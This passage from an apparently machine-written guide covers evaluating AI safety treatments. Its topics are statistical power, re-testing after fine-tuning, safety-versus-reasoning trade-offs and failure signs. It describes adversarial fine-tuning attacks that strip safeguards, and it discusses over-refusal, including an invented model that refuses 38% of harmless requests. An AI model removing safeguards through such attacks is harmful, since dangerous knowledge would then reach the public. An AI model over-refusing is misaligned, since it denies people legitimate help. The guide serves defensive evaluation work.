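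An average score can make it easy to miss lost knowledge in subjects close to the forget domain. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts equally, a fall of 40 points in virology lowers the average by only 0.7 points. The developer needs separate scores for the subjects nearest the forget domain, and questions from people who work in them. For a biology filter, she could ask vaccine researchers to write questions they would want a model to answer, then compare how the filtered model and the random-removal control do on them.

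### Hard reasoning, and how many questions it takes

Easy reasoning tests can fail to show a loss of ability. After SafeChain training, Huang and colleagues' main model lost about 5% of its earlier score on MATH500, 12% on GPQA and 25% on AIME24. The loss was smallest on MATH500, where the model had started near the maximum score. This evidence is only suggestive, because the loss on AIME24 amounts to three problems.

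A good test leaves room for the score to fall, so the developer might choose one on which the untreated model scores between 30% and 70%. SuperGPQA, one of the tests used in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), covers graduate-level knowledge and reasoning in 285 disciplines. For mathematics, problems from several years of a competition are better than the 30 from a single year.

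The number of questions matters as much as their difficulty. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 95% on 299 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If two models with this accuracy are tested on separate questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, much larger than FuSaR's gain of 0.67 points on ARC-Challenge.

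Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall from 95% to 94%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (its power). If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number each one needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.0564)}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}100.$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting larger losses takes far fewer questions. By the same formula, about 90 per model would be enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 50% to 30% in a nearby subject.

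Giving both models the same questions also reduces the number. Most questions are easy or hard for both, so they reveal nothing about the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the untreated model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the treated model gets right. The number of questions is then

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[b + c - (b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}.$$

In each row of the table, accuracy falls by 1 point.

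| Only the untreated model is right | Only the treated model is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 4.7% | 8,100 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0% | 780 |

In the top row, the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. Treated and untreated versions of the same model usually make many of the same mistakes, so they fall nearer the lower rows. Reasoning models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, which raises both $b$ and $c$. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise.

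None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. A model retrained on the same data with a different random seed may score a point or two higher or lower. SafeTuneBed averages its results over three seeds. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to allow this, but pretraining rarely does.

### Testing again after more training

A model that looks safe on release may not stay safe after a customer fine-tunes it, as Maini and colleagues found when they fine-tuned theirs on school mathematics. The developer should therefore fine-tune the model on harmless data similar to what customers would use, then repeat the safety and ability tests, because fine-tuning can change both.

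Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder test to run well, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier studies of dangerous biology knowledge, four of which stopped after 20 steps or fewer. Their own filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, but a developer shouldn't assume that hers will. She should try several learning rates, run attacks that train all the model's weights and others that train only a small set of added weights, and plot the score against the number of steps. It also helps to run the attack on a model whose safeguard is known to be weak, because an attack that fails there is probably inadequate.

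### When no model wins on both counts

Often one model is safer while another reasons better. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on four models, and none of the 36 combinations lowered both the attack success rate and over-refusal. To choose between models, a developer can plot each one's safety against its ability and discard any that another model beats on both. She can then set a minimum for one measure and, among the models that meet it, pick the one that scores best on the other.

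The four models in this table are invented.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Accuracy on hard reasoning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 4% |
| B | 82% | 66% | 9% |
| C | 70% | 58% | 12% |
| D | 95% | 48% | 38% |

Model B is safer than C and reasons better, so the developer can rule out C. Among A, B and D, the safer a model is, the worse it reasons. If she requires at least 65% on reasoning, A and B remain, and she picks B because it is safer. If she requires at least 90% safe responses, only D remains, and she has to decide whether she can release a model that refuses 38% of harmless requests. She should set these minimums before she sees the results, or she may be tempted to choose minimums that favour the model she already likes.

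She should also discard a model only if the differences are larger than the uncertainty. If C had scored 81% and 65%, it might really be as good as B.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the untreated reasoning model and the versions trained on SafeChain and DirectRefusal all stay on the plot, because each gain in safety came with a loss in reasoning. A developer who required an average reasoning score of at least 50% would choose the SafeChain version. But it still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful requests, so she might reasonably reject all three.

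### Signs of common failures

Some failures leave patterns that a developer can look for in the raw outputs:

- **Empty or very short traces.** If traces on mathematics problems become much shorter and accuracy falls, the model has probably learned to stop reasoning. Traces that never end are a different problem. Ri and colleagues cut off any trace at 16,384 tokens and made the model respond, which less than 1% of the untreated models' outputs needed. That share is worth reporting for every treated model.
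- **A low attack success rate because of incoherence.** A model that answers harmful requests with gibberish looks safe to most judges. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (2026), a paper on models that process images, has its judge flag empty, nonsensical and parroted responses separately. If there are many of these, the developer should check whether harmless questions on the same subject also produce gibberish.
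- **A collapse in one nearby subject.** The general average stays level, but one subject falls well below the random-removal control. The filter probably deleted too much harmless text, and a sample of the deleted documents will usually show what kind.
- **Safety that vanishes after benign fine-tuning.** If harmful answers return within a few dozen steps on harmless data, the treatment probably suppressed the behaviour without removing what produced it. A hosted model may still be usable if its developer controls all further training, but an open-weight model has lost its main protection.
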